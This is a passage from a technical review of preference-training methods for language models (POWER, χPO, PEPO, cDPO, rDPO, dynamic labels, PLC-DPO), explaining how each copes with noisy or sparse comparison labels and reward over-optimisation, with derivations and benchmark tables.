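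If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the extra term is ordinary supervised training on those responses, so there is no need to simulate an adversary or compute an interval.

The supervised term raises the probability of responses that people often chose. Because probabilities must add up to one, this lowers the probability of all the others, including a poor response that won once. The term does not measure uncertainty directly. It has the same effect on a response that lost 500 comparisons as on one that people never compared, because neither was ever chosen.

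### POWER

Rashidinejad and Tian replace the KL penalty in the adversarial objective with a weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. They make this change because the guarantee for the KL version becomes weaker as the policy used for comparison moves away from the reference policy, even if the data cover it well. Their recommended weight is one over the response's length in tokens, $w(y)=1/|y|$. With the chosen responses as the baseline, the resulting method, POWER, maximises the average over the dataset of

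$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-)}{|y^-|}+\frac1{|y^+|}-\frac1{|y^-|}\right]\right)+\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}$$

The first part resembles SimPO, except that the margin depends on the lengths of the two responses instead of being fixed. The second part is the supervised term, here divided by length.

The derivation drops the average weight of the policy's own responses as though it did not depend on the reward. This is correct if all weights are equal, but not if they depend on length. The missing term is $\eta\beta$ times the average of $1/|y|$, which is tiny for responses of ordinary length, so the formula remains a good approximation.

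The guarantee applies to the adversarial objective from which the formula comes. With high probability, the learned policy's value falls short of any chosen comparison policy's value by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[(C^2+1)(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+\log(L|\mathcal V|)\Big]$$

In this bound, $R$ is the range of possible rewards, $L$ is the maximum response length and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The factor $\iota$ depends on the flexibility of the reward model and the confidence level of the guarantee. $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the comparison policy that accounts for shared features. It is the largest ratio, over all reward functions the model can represent, of the error in the reward gap between that policy and the baseline to the typical error on pairs in the dataset.

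Weighting by length keeps the last term small. With 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and up to 2,000 tokens per response, $\log(L|\mathcal V|)$ is about 19, whereas an unweighted entropy could reach 23,500. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is a bigger problem. For $R=3$ and 100,000 comparisons, dividing it by $\sqrt N$ gives 1.4, even before multiplying by $\iota$ and the unknown constant. No policy can lose more than 3, so the bound is little help in predicting how well POWER will do on a real dataset. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that poor coverage of bad policies does no harm.

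In the uniform-start version of the Type I problem, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best policy despite the misleading label if

$$\eta>\frac{2+e}{N-(2+e)}$$

For 1,000 comparisons the threshold is 0.0047. The single label raises option 3's logit with a force of at most $\beta/N$, while the supervised term lowers it with a force of about $\eta\beta$ times the option's probability, which the caps on the logits keep above 15%. A large enough $\eta$ therefore outweighs the label. (The proof uses only the logits of the uniform-start version. The strong-start version needs a threshold of about 0.0065.)

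All responses in these problems have length one, so the weights and the length margin have no effect. The supervised term provides all the protection, and the same calculation shows that it would also protect DPO.

### The dispute over staying near the reference policy

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes χPO, a method that makes the penalty for leaving the reference policy much steeper. Under the usual KL penalty, a response's learned reward is $\beta\log z$ plus a constant, where $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In χPO it is $\beta(z+\log z)$ plus a constant, so a large increase in probability requires a far larger lead in reward than under the KL penalty.

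With $\beta=0.1$, an undeserved lead of 1 in learned reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 under the KL penalty. A response that the reference policy produces once in a million times would then have a probability of about 2%. With the chi-squared term added, it would be only about nine times as likely as under the reference policy.

Penalising divergence from the reference policy amounts to pessimism if the preference data come from that policy, because responses that are rare under it are then also rare in the data. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1$, then equals the coverage coefficient minus one, so penalising it favours policies that the data cover well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved their guarantee, which needs only single-policy coverage, assuming that the data come from the reference policy.

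Rashidinejad and Tian's counterexample does not make this assumption. In their strong-start problem, χPO raises the probability of the worthless option from 16% to 33%. Because the probability only doubles, even a steep penalty for leaving the reference policy does little to prevent the increase.

This kind of penalty can also hold back good responses. If a response won nearly all of 1,000 comparisons but the reference policy almost never produces it, χPO restrains it as strongly as a response with one lucky label. Which side's proof is more relevant depends on whether a developer collects comparisons of the model's own responses or reuses comparisons of other models' responses.

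Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments with Llama-3-8B models include both cases. For the first two columns of results, they used existing comparisons, about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 and 61,000 from UltraFeedback. For the last two, the initial model wrote new responses to prompts from the same datasets, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt. The table below gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

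| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | UltraFeedback, existing | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |

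χPO did much worse than DPO with existing comparisons, and as well or slightly better with the model's own responses. The theory predicts this pattern, but the initial model also differed between the two cases, so the source of the data may not be the only cause.

The results for the supervised term are less encouraging. Adding it to DPO lowered the win rate in three of the four settings. POWER beat DPO in all four, but SimPO, which has no supervised term, beat DPO in three of them. Comparing POWER with SimPO comes closer to isolating POWER's pessimistic part, although the two methods also use different margins. POWER gained about 4 points over SimPO in two settings and almost nothing in the other two. However, Rashidinejad and Tian report that removing the supervised term from their full method made it worse.

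### An ensemble trained on separate comparisons

PEPO, introduced in the 2026 paper on DPO, can use data from a policy other than the reference policy, even if that policy is unknown. It divides the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small sets of extra weights instead of $L$ full models. A slight shift in the loss makes each policy learn a smaller reward gap from its labels. After a correction puts the policies' rewards on a common scale, the ensemble gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy in it assigns.

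Each member of PEPO's ensemble is trained on a separate set of labels, unlike the members of the ensembles described earlier. If a poor response wins its only comparison, only the member trained on that label raises the response's probability. The others leave it near its original value, so taking the minimum across members discards the lucky result.

There are too many possible responses to add up these minimum probabilities, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the ensemble's minimum divided by that member's own probability. If one of two members gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the minimum is 0.1 for each answer. Ignoring the scale correction, PEPO then accepts one draw in five on average. The more the members disagree, the longer generation takes. A faster version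 takes the minimum one token at a time, with some loss of quality.

In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose over the first few epochs of training on UltraFeedback and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble had at least two members for the 7-billion-parameter models, or three for Llama. At their best epochs, token-level PEPO, χPO and DPO with a supervised term had win rates of 76.1%, 70.7% and 69.7% for Llama, and 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4% for Mistral.

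These results complicate the case against χPO. It beat the supervised term on both models here, even though other models had written the UltraFeedback responses. But it lost by 6 points in Rashidinejad and Tian's experiment with the same dataset. The two studies started from different models and chose when to stop in different ways, so neither shows which form of pessimism works better on reused data.

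The PEPO paper says that both competing methods lose their guarantees on such data because they rely on knowing the data distribution. That claim seems too strong for the supervised term, which needs only samples of chosen responses, and every preference dataset contains those.

PEPO's guarantee covers only the case in which each pair of prompt and response has a separate entry and learning about one pair does not affect another. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for a language model. The theory also requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. For 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses to each and 95% confidence, the formula requires 67 members. Adding members leaves each with less data, and a larger ensemble did worse in the experiments with Zephyr and Mistral. PEPO produces a sampling rule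 rather than a single set of weights, so developers cannot train the result further and PEPO suits only the last stage of training.

### Safeguards for best-of-N

Best-of-N has some built-in protection because it can make any response at most $N$ times as probable as it was under the reference policy. If a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses are badly overrated, the chance that at least one appears among $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is less than $Np$. For $p=0.001$, the chance is 1% with ten draws but 63% with a thousand.

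The gains from a larger $N$ shrink at the same time. If the learned reward ranks responses correctly, the best of $N$ beats a single draw from the reference policy with probability $N/(N+1)$, which is 91% for ten draws and 99% for a hundred. Suppose the ranking is correct except that 0.1% of responses are worthless and always score highest. The true win rate is then roughly

$$(1-p)^N\,\frac{N}{N+1}$$

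| $N$ | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 37% |

The best value of $N$ here is about 31, but finding it requires knowing how common such errors are or having trustworthy ratings for some responses. Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the turning point in true reward.

Theorists disagree about whether a well-chosen $N$ is enough. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that if the learned reward has a small mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, best-of-N is not optimal for average true reward, but a variant with a chi-squared penalty is optimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that tuned best-of-N mostly did better than this variant in the 2025 paper's experiments,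 in either quality or the number of samples needed.

They argue that the earlier analysis measured the wrong things. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every learned reward would change the squared error without changing any choice. They instead measure how often the learned and true rewards rank two responses from the reference policy differently, and judge the result by its true win rate. On these measures, best-of-N with a tuned $N$ is optimal in win rate and in the number of samples it needs.

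The choice of measure matters because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Once a response beats 99% of the alternatives, a better one adds almost nothing to the win rate, so there is little reason to risk a very large $N$. Average reward, however, may keep rising at the top of the scale. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small error on their measure does not guarantee a small loss in average reward, so the two results apply to different measures of performance.

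The win rate still falls if $N$ is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises raising a response's probability above a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. They prove that the variant's performance does not decline as $N$ grows. Both theories assume that the learned reward is accurate on the reference policy's own responses, which may not be true if the comparisons used responses from other models.

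A method called caution adjusts individual scores instead. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. When the network predicts a new response's representation badly, the response is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from its learned reward. Training the network requires prompts and responses but no preference labels.

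They tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems, after training the small network only on GSM8K prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
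| Reward and caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy at large $N$ and raised peak accuracy by 3 points. Predicting an internal representation was important. When the small network had to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy at $N=512$ never exceeded 74.9% at any penalty strength.

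On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores. The reward model was evidently a poor guide to these problems, so the results show more about the value of avoiding unusual answers than about correcting a useful reward.

Caution mainly addresses errors on responses unlike the model's usual output. It does not measure how many labels support a score, so it would not penalise a typical-looking response whose reward comes from one lucky comparison.

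### What pessimism costs

Pessimism protects against overrated responses by discounting all rarely compared responses, including good ones. Its guarantee does not protect the good option in the Type II problem, where a policy that always produces that option has a coverage coefficient of $2N$.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER fails in this problem for every $\beta>0$ and $\eta\ge0$. After one misleading label, the good option falls from 58% to 33%, which costs 0.24 in true reward, the same as with DPO. The supervised term adds to the damage. Nearly all the chosen responses are worthless, and raising their probability takes it from the good option. (The proof for DPO with a supervised term mistakenly counts the good option as the chosen response in its single comparison, and POWER's proof repeats this. Correcting the mistake makes the downward push slightly stronger.)

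No value of $\eta$ works for both the uniform-start Type I problem and the Type II problem, even when the Type II label is correct. With 1,000 comparisons and a small $\beta$, POWER rejects the lucky option completely in the Type I problem only if $\eta$ is at least 0.0024. In the Type II problem, with a single correct label, the good option stays at its original level only if $\eta$ is below 0.0009. A larger $\beta$ widens this gap, and a larger dataset lowers both limits in about the same proportion.

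For any $\eta$ that gives full protection in the first problem, POWER reduces the good option to 33% in the second whenever the dataset has at most one comparison involving it, regardless of the label. This happens in about 74% of datasets. DPO lowers the good option only when it loses more comparisons than it wins, which happens in about 12% of datasets. In this example, pessimism makes the Type II failure about six times as common.

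PEPO has a similar bias. Suppose that a response has one comparison in each of three subsets, and that the true reward gap in each comparison is 1. A majority vote over the three labels would be wrong 18% of the time, whether the response is the better or the worse one. Under PEPO, a poor response gains only if all three members favour it, which happens by chance only 2% of the time. But one unfavourable label is enough to pull a good response down, and a good response gets at least one 61% of the time.

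This trade-off can still be worthwhile when a prompt has many good responses, because overrated responses then do more harm than underrated ones. Pessimism is riskier when the initial model already has a valuable behaviour that the preference data rarely include.

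## Trusting doubtful labels less and collecting new ones

Developers can limit how far a doubtful label moves the policy in either direction, instead of discounting every rarely compared response. They can also collect more comparisons, but which errors these correct depends on which responses the policy still produces.

### The same correction for every label

Write $u$ for DPO's learned reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so that its loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

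$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second part and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, this loss equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on the original labels.

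*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows how flipped labels shift the gap DPO learns, even with unlimited labels. As before, flipping 20% of labels shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.57. The table compares this gap with those from the two corrections at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and also gives the gap each loss favours when a pair has only one label.

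| Method | Unlimited labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.57 | infinite |
| cDPO | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 1.00 | infinite |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) prevents a lone label from driving the gap to infinity, but it does not undo the flips. They have already shrunk the gap, and the soft labels shrink it again. Robust DPO (rDPO) recovers the true gap when labels are plentiful, but it gives a lone label more influence. DPO widens a gap $u$ with force $\sigma(-u)$, which fades as the gap grows. For rDPO the force is $\sigma(-u)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, this never falls below one third, and at a gap of 3 it is eight times the force of DPO.

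Neither formula includes the number of comparisons, so both apply the same $\varepsilon$ to a response that people compared a thousand times and one they compared once. In the three-option problems, cDPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ ends at the same bad policies as DPO for any $\beta$ below 1.39, because the caps on the logits stop the gap from growing before the soft label does.

A single flip rate also fails when mistakes favour one side. Qu and colleagues' model lets the flip rate depend on the pair and on which response is better. Suppose the better response is short, and annotators reverse 40% of the labels that should favour it but none of the others. With a true gap of 1, the better response wins only 44% of its comparisons, so DPO learns a gap of −0.25. About 29% of the labels are wrong overall. Running rDPO on the assumption that 29% of labels were flipped at random would move the gap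 further in the wrong direction, to −0.61.

Qu and colleagues prove that suitable weights could restore the gap that clean labels would give. In the example with 20% random flips, labels for the better response would need about 1.5 times the weight of the others. Calculating such weights requires the clean preferences, so their method learns the weights indirectly. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and favours weights under which the model's preference stays the same. A model that always preferred longer answers could also pass that check.

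Robust DPO (rDPO) can do well when the flips are random. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset after flipping 10% of the labels. rDPO's win rate against the model before preference training was 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for the best of three rounds of ordinary DPO.

### Letting the model revise the labels

Stopping training early limits the influence of labels on rarely compared responses. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A response with 73 wins and 27 losses then has 46 times the reward of one that won its only comparison. However, rewards after one step may still be far from their true values.

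Iterative data smoothing, their remedy for reward overfitting, lets training continue but changes the labels along the way. In each epoch, the method first updates the reward model on the current labels. It then moves every label $y$ part of the way towards the probability that the updated model predicts:

$$y \;\leftarrow\; (1-\gamma)\,y+\gamma\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(a')\big)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the two responses, $y$ starts at 1 if $a$ won and 0 if it lost, and $\gamma$ is the step size for labels.

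Consider one pair on its own. Let $c$ be its share of the dataset's comparisons, $\hat\mu$ the first response's share of wins, $d$ the learned gap and $s$ the pair's average label, which starts at $\hat\mu$. With step size $\alpha$ for the reward, each round makes two changes:

$$d \leftarrow d+\alpha c\,\big(s-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad s \leftarrow s+\gamma\,\big(\sigma(d)-s\big)$$

The outcome depends on whether the gap or the labels change faster. For a common pair, $\alpha c$ is much larger than $\gamma$, so the gap matches the recorded share of wins before the labels have moved far. For a rare pair, the labels reach the model's own prediction before the gap has moved, leaving the model nothing more to learn from them.

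Rashidinejad and Tian apply a similar idea directly to the policy, with $d$ now the difference between two logits. They call the result dynamic labels. Each pair has a label $l$ that starts at 1, which means taking the recorded preferences at face value. They then ask which value of $l$ would leave the gap unchanged at the next step. The answer is the stationary label:

$$\bar l \;=\; \frac{\sigma(d)-(1-\hat\mu)}{2\hat\mu-1}$$

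It equals 1 when the policy already matches the data, and 0.5 when the policy is indifferent between the two responses. (It is undefined if each response won exactly half the comparisons.) The update moves the label towards this value:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t$$

Under the theorem, if a pair's share of the comparisons is below a threshold, its gap stays within a small tolerance of the initial model's gap. If the share is above a second, higher threshold, the squared difference between $\sigma(d)$ and $\hat\mu$ falls exponentially during training. A larger $\gamma$ makes the method more conservative, because a pair then needs more comparisons before the policy follows them.

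Writing $s$ for $\hat\mu l+(1-\hat\mu)(1-l)$, the share of wins that the dynamic label implies, turns their equations into the two updates above. This makes it possible to work out where training ends. When the steps are small, $\gamma d+\alpha c s$ stays constant throughout, and both updates stop once $s=\sigma(d)$. If $d_0$ is the initial gap, the final gap therefore satisfies

$$d_\infty \;=\; d_0+\frac{\alpha c}{\gamma}\,\big(\hat\mu-\sigma(d_\infty)\big)$$

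Fitting the original labels with a quadratic penalty for moving away from $d_0$ would give the same gap. Dynamic labels are therefore a form of shrinkage towards the initial model rather than the average, and this shrinkage is strongest for the pairs with the fewest comparisons.

These examples use 1,000 comparisons and $\alpha/\gamma=100$. When two options start with equal logits, make up nearly the whole dataset and one wins 73% of the time, the gap between their logits ends at 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. In the Type II problem, the good option's logit starts 1 above its opponent's, and the option loses its only comparison. With the other logits fixed, its lead falls to 0.93 and its probability falls from 58% to 56%, compared with 33% under DPO. In the strong-start Type I problem, the lucky label raises the worthless option's probability from 16% to 17%, compared with 33% under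 DPO.

The formula also shows that the model never matches the data exactly on a common pair unless it did so at the start. The theorem's bound for common pairs shrinks towards zero as training continues, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily long runs.

Zhu and colleagues analyse their method with slightly different equations, in which a pair's wins and losses share a single label. The only resting point of these equations is a gap of zero and a label of one half, so even a common pair would eventually lose its gap. Their guarantee covers only the period before the labels have moved much. Their algorithm as written gives each comparison its own label, so the formula above applies with $d_0=0$ and the gap survives.

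The two methods therefore differ mainly in their starting point. Data smoothing leaves a rarely compared response with nearly the same reward as its opponent, while dynamic labels leave it with nearly the initial model's odds. Rashidinejad and Tian draw this contrast, but it matters less once an optimiser with a KL penalty uses the smoothed reward, since equal rewards also preserve the initial odds. The remaining difference comes from the small gap in reward, which is 0.05 after one label with $\alpha c/\gamma=0.1$ and still multiplies the odds by 1.6 at $\beta=0.1$.

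### What the theory leaves out

Both analyses give every response its own reward or logit and treat each pair in isolation. In most language-model datasets each exact pair occurs once, so all pairs have the same $c$, and any distinction between rare and common has to come from features that pairs share. If many other comparisons support a label, the model's prediction soon matches it and the label barely changes. If they conflict with it, the model fits the label slowly and the label moves towards the model's prediction. This should help with isolated mistakes, but it should also weaken correct labels that contradict a widely shared bias, such as a label in favour of a good short answer when most labels favour long ones.

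Dynamic labels keep the trained model close to the initial model on rarely compared responses, so the results there depend on how good the initial model is. If it often produces a poor response that people have seldom compared, the trained model will too. Rashidinejad and Tian combine dynamic labels with POWER in a method called POWER-DL, which lets a developer balance trust in the initial model against caution about rare responses. They give separate guarantees for the two parts but none for the combination.

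Zhu and colleagues tested data smoothing on their three-option construction, extended to 10 and 20 options with 60 comparisons. The smoothed reward led to the best option even with a weak KL penalty, while ordinary and pessimistic estimates both led to over-optimisation. They think pessimism failed because the rewards had no size limit. The test used one random seed.

Their language-model test is more informative about over-optimisation because it measured gold reward during training. A 6-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of HH responses by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When PPO optimised a policy against an ordinary learned reward, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, it kept rising. This suggests that fitting individual labels too closely contributed to the fall, although smoothing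 also shrinks reward gaps, so the policy may have moved less in the same number of steps. Each update moved the labels 70% of the way to the model's prediction, much faster than the slow updates the theorem covers. The experimenters also restored the best version of the reward model after every epoch.

### Reversing labels that look wrong

The newer *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reverses suspicious labels instead of only weakening them. It treats each comparison as a mixture of three cases: the label is clean, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie from which the model should learn no strong preference. It weighs these cases using the policy's own learned reward gap for the pair, expressed as the number of standard deviations $z$ above or below a running average. A high $z$ supports a clean label, a very low $z$ supports a flip, and support for a tie peaks near zero.

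These weights then mix three losses: the usual DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and one that pulls the gap towards zero. For example, if the three cases start with equal weight and $z$ is used without adjustment, a pair at $z=-2$ puts 96% of its weight on the reversed label. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and the correction is then strongest for pairs where one case clearly outweighs the others.

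PLC-DPO's mean win rate against DPO was 60.5% across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. It beat DPO on all seven benchmarks when used to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it lost to DPO on two benchmarks, with win rates of 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the larger model's answers, PLC-DPO led ROPO, another robust method, by 6 points on one benchmark and 0.25 points on another.

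The method does not count comparisons either. It can correct an unlucky label on a rare response only if the model has learned from other pairs that the response is good. Because it measures gaps against an average, some pairs will always look suspicious, even in a dataset without mistakes. A widespread bias is a greater danger. Dr. DPO scored below chance when labels were flipped by length, probably because it discounted correct labels. A method that reverses labels could flip those correct labels too, adding evidence for the false rule. Cho, Ahn and Yun report that they checked for such self-confirmation and found the sorting stable.

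### The 2024 tests of POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian tested POWER-DL in the same four settings as POWER. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, both against GPT-4-Turbo. The last column shows the best of the 13 competing methods apart from DPO.

| Data and benchmark | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
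| HelpSteer2, existing: AlpacaEval | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% | 26.2% (SPPO) |
| HelpSteer2, existing: Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% | 13.7% (SimPO) |
| UltraFeedback, existing: AlpacaEval | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 24.4% (SimPO) |
| UltraFeedback, existing: Arena-Hard | 13.3% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 16.4% (SimPO) |
| HelpSteer2, own responses: AlpacaEval | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% | 43.2% (SimPO) |
| HelpSteer2, own responses: Arena-Hard | 29.6% | 31.5% | 34.8% | 35.8% (χPO) |
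| UltraFeedback, own responses: AlpacaEval | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 46.0% (DPO with supervised term) |
| UltraFeedback, own responses: Arena-Hard | 38.4% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 39.5% (cDPO) |

Dynamic labels added between 1.3 and 3.6 points to POWER in all eight rows. POWER-DL was the best method in seven of them, and χPO beat it in the other. POWER-DL lost some of its lead when answer length was not controlled. In the last setting, its AlpacaEval win rate without length control was 43.8%, lower than that of five other methods, including ROPO at 45.6%. Conservative DPO stayed within 1.5 points of DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval in every setting, but gained nearly 5 points on Arena-Hard in one.

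These results do not show which type of error the method reduced. A win rate averages over all of a model's responses, so it would rise if training rejected an overrated response, kept an underrated one or learned more from well-covered pairs. In the two settings that used the model's own responses, the labels came directly from a reward model's scores and were not sampled randomly from a Bradley-Terry model. Any errors that dynamic labels corrected there were therefore different from the chance errors in the three-option problems.

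Scores on other tasks come a little closer to measuring Type II damage, because they can show whether training removed an ability that the initial model had. On GSM8K, POWER-DL matched or beat the initial model in every setting, with gains of up to 7 points, while SimPO sometimes scored considerably lower. But SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy near the initial model, so the drop may not come from misleading labels on rare responses. A direct test would be to deliberately mislabel some rare good and rare poor responses, then track the probability of each group during training.

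The results in the table come from the method's developers. The 2026 tests of PLC-DPO compared it with DPO and eight other preference-training methods, but not with POWER-DL.

### Which errors new comparisons reach

All these methods work with a fixed dataset. If developers can pay for new labels, they can have people compare responses from the current policy, which improves coverage of the kinds of responses it now produces. The policy produces overrated responses often, so the new labels expose those errors, but it seldom produces underrated ones, so their errors can last.

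Suppose a policy chooses between a standard answer, known to have reward 0, and a doubtful response that has been compared only once. The initial model was equally likely to give either one. With half a win added to each side, the doubtful response gets a learned reward of 1.10 if it won its comparison and −1.10 if it lost. The policy then writes 1,000 responses, and people compare each one with the standard answer.

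| | Poor response after a lucky win | Good response after an unlucky loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected appearances at $\beta=1$ | 750 | 250 |
| Expected appearances at $\beta=0.1$ | nearly 1,000 | 0.02 |

With the weaker penalty, the first round of new labels brings down the poor response's inflated reward. The good response appears only once in about 59,000 samples, so there is a 98% chance that the round leaves its reward unchanged. Stronger optimisation therefore makes overrated responses easier to correct and underrated ones harder. Denrell and March (2001) called this kind of pattern the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

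Whether new labels correct an overrated response also depends on what people compare it with. If both responses in each pair came from the policy at $\beta=0.1$, almost every pair would contain the poor response twice, and 1,000 pairs would contain about 0.03 useful comparisons on average. Two samples from a language model are rarely identical, but they can share a flaw. If every answer is a list, people can't show whether lists are better than prose by comparing the policy's answers with one another.

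Drawing one response in each pair from the initial model would help with both problems. The overrated response would be compared with real alternatives, and a good response that the initial model often produces, like the one in the Type II problem, would keep appearing in the pairs.

If the initial model rarely produces the good response, developers can choose comparisons optimistically, by adding uncertainty to the estimated reward instead of subtracting it. After one loss, the good response's estimate is −1.10 with a standard error of 1.63. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of 1.58, which is above the standard answer's reward of 0, so the response would get another comparison. Developers could still subtract uncertainty when they train the final policy.

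New comparisons from the same kind of annotator remove sampling error only, so a shared preference for length would survive every round.

### Noise over repeated rounds of DPO

Fu and Xue tested what happens when labels stay noisy over three rounds. The first round used existing pairs from HH. Before each later round, the current model wrote new responses to the training prompts, and the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked them to form new pairs. In every round, Fu and Xue swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with probability $p$. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy, except in the last column, where Fu and Xue's proposed method used a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier models.

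| Labels swapped ($p$) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

At a noise ratio of 50% the labels are random, so the win rate stays close to 50%. At 70% most labels favour the worse response, so the data consistently train the model towards the opposite of the original preferences. Successful training on these mostly reversed labels explains the fall from 49.2% to 42.8% in that row better than Fu and Xue's interpretation, which is that noise accumulates and grows over the rounds.

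In the rows for 10% and 30%, the win rate peaked in the second round and then fell by about 2 points, whereas without added flips it rose in every round. With 1,000 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so either fall could be due to chance. Other measurements at 10% support a real decline. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between the second and third rounds, and the score from UltraRM-13B fell on both sets of prompts.

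Averaging the reference policy raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points with no added label flips, 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and 5.7 points with 30% flipped. Since it helped almost as much without added noise, it probably corrects something more general than wrong labels, such as a reference policy that drifts further from the initial model each round. Fu and Xue did not track individual responses, so their experiment does not show whether good responses with unlucky labels disappeared from later rounds.
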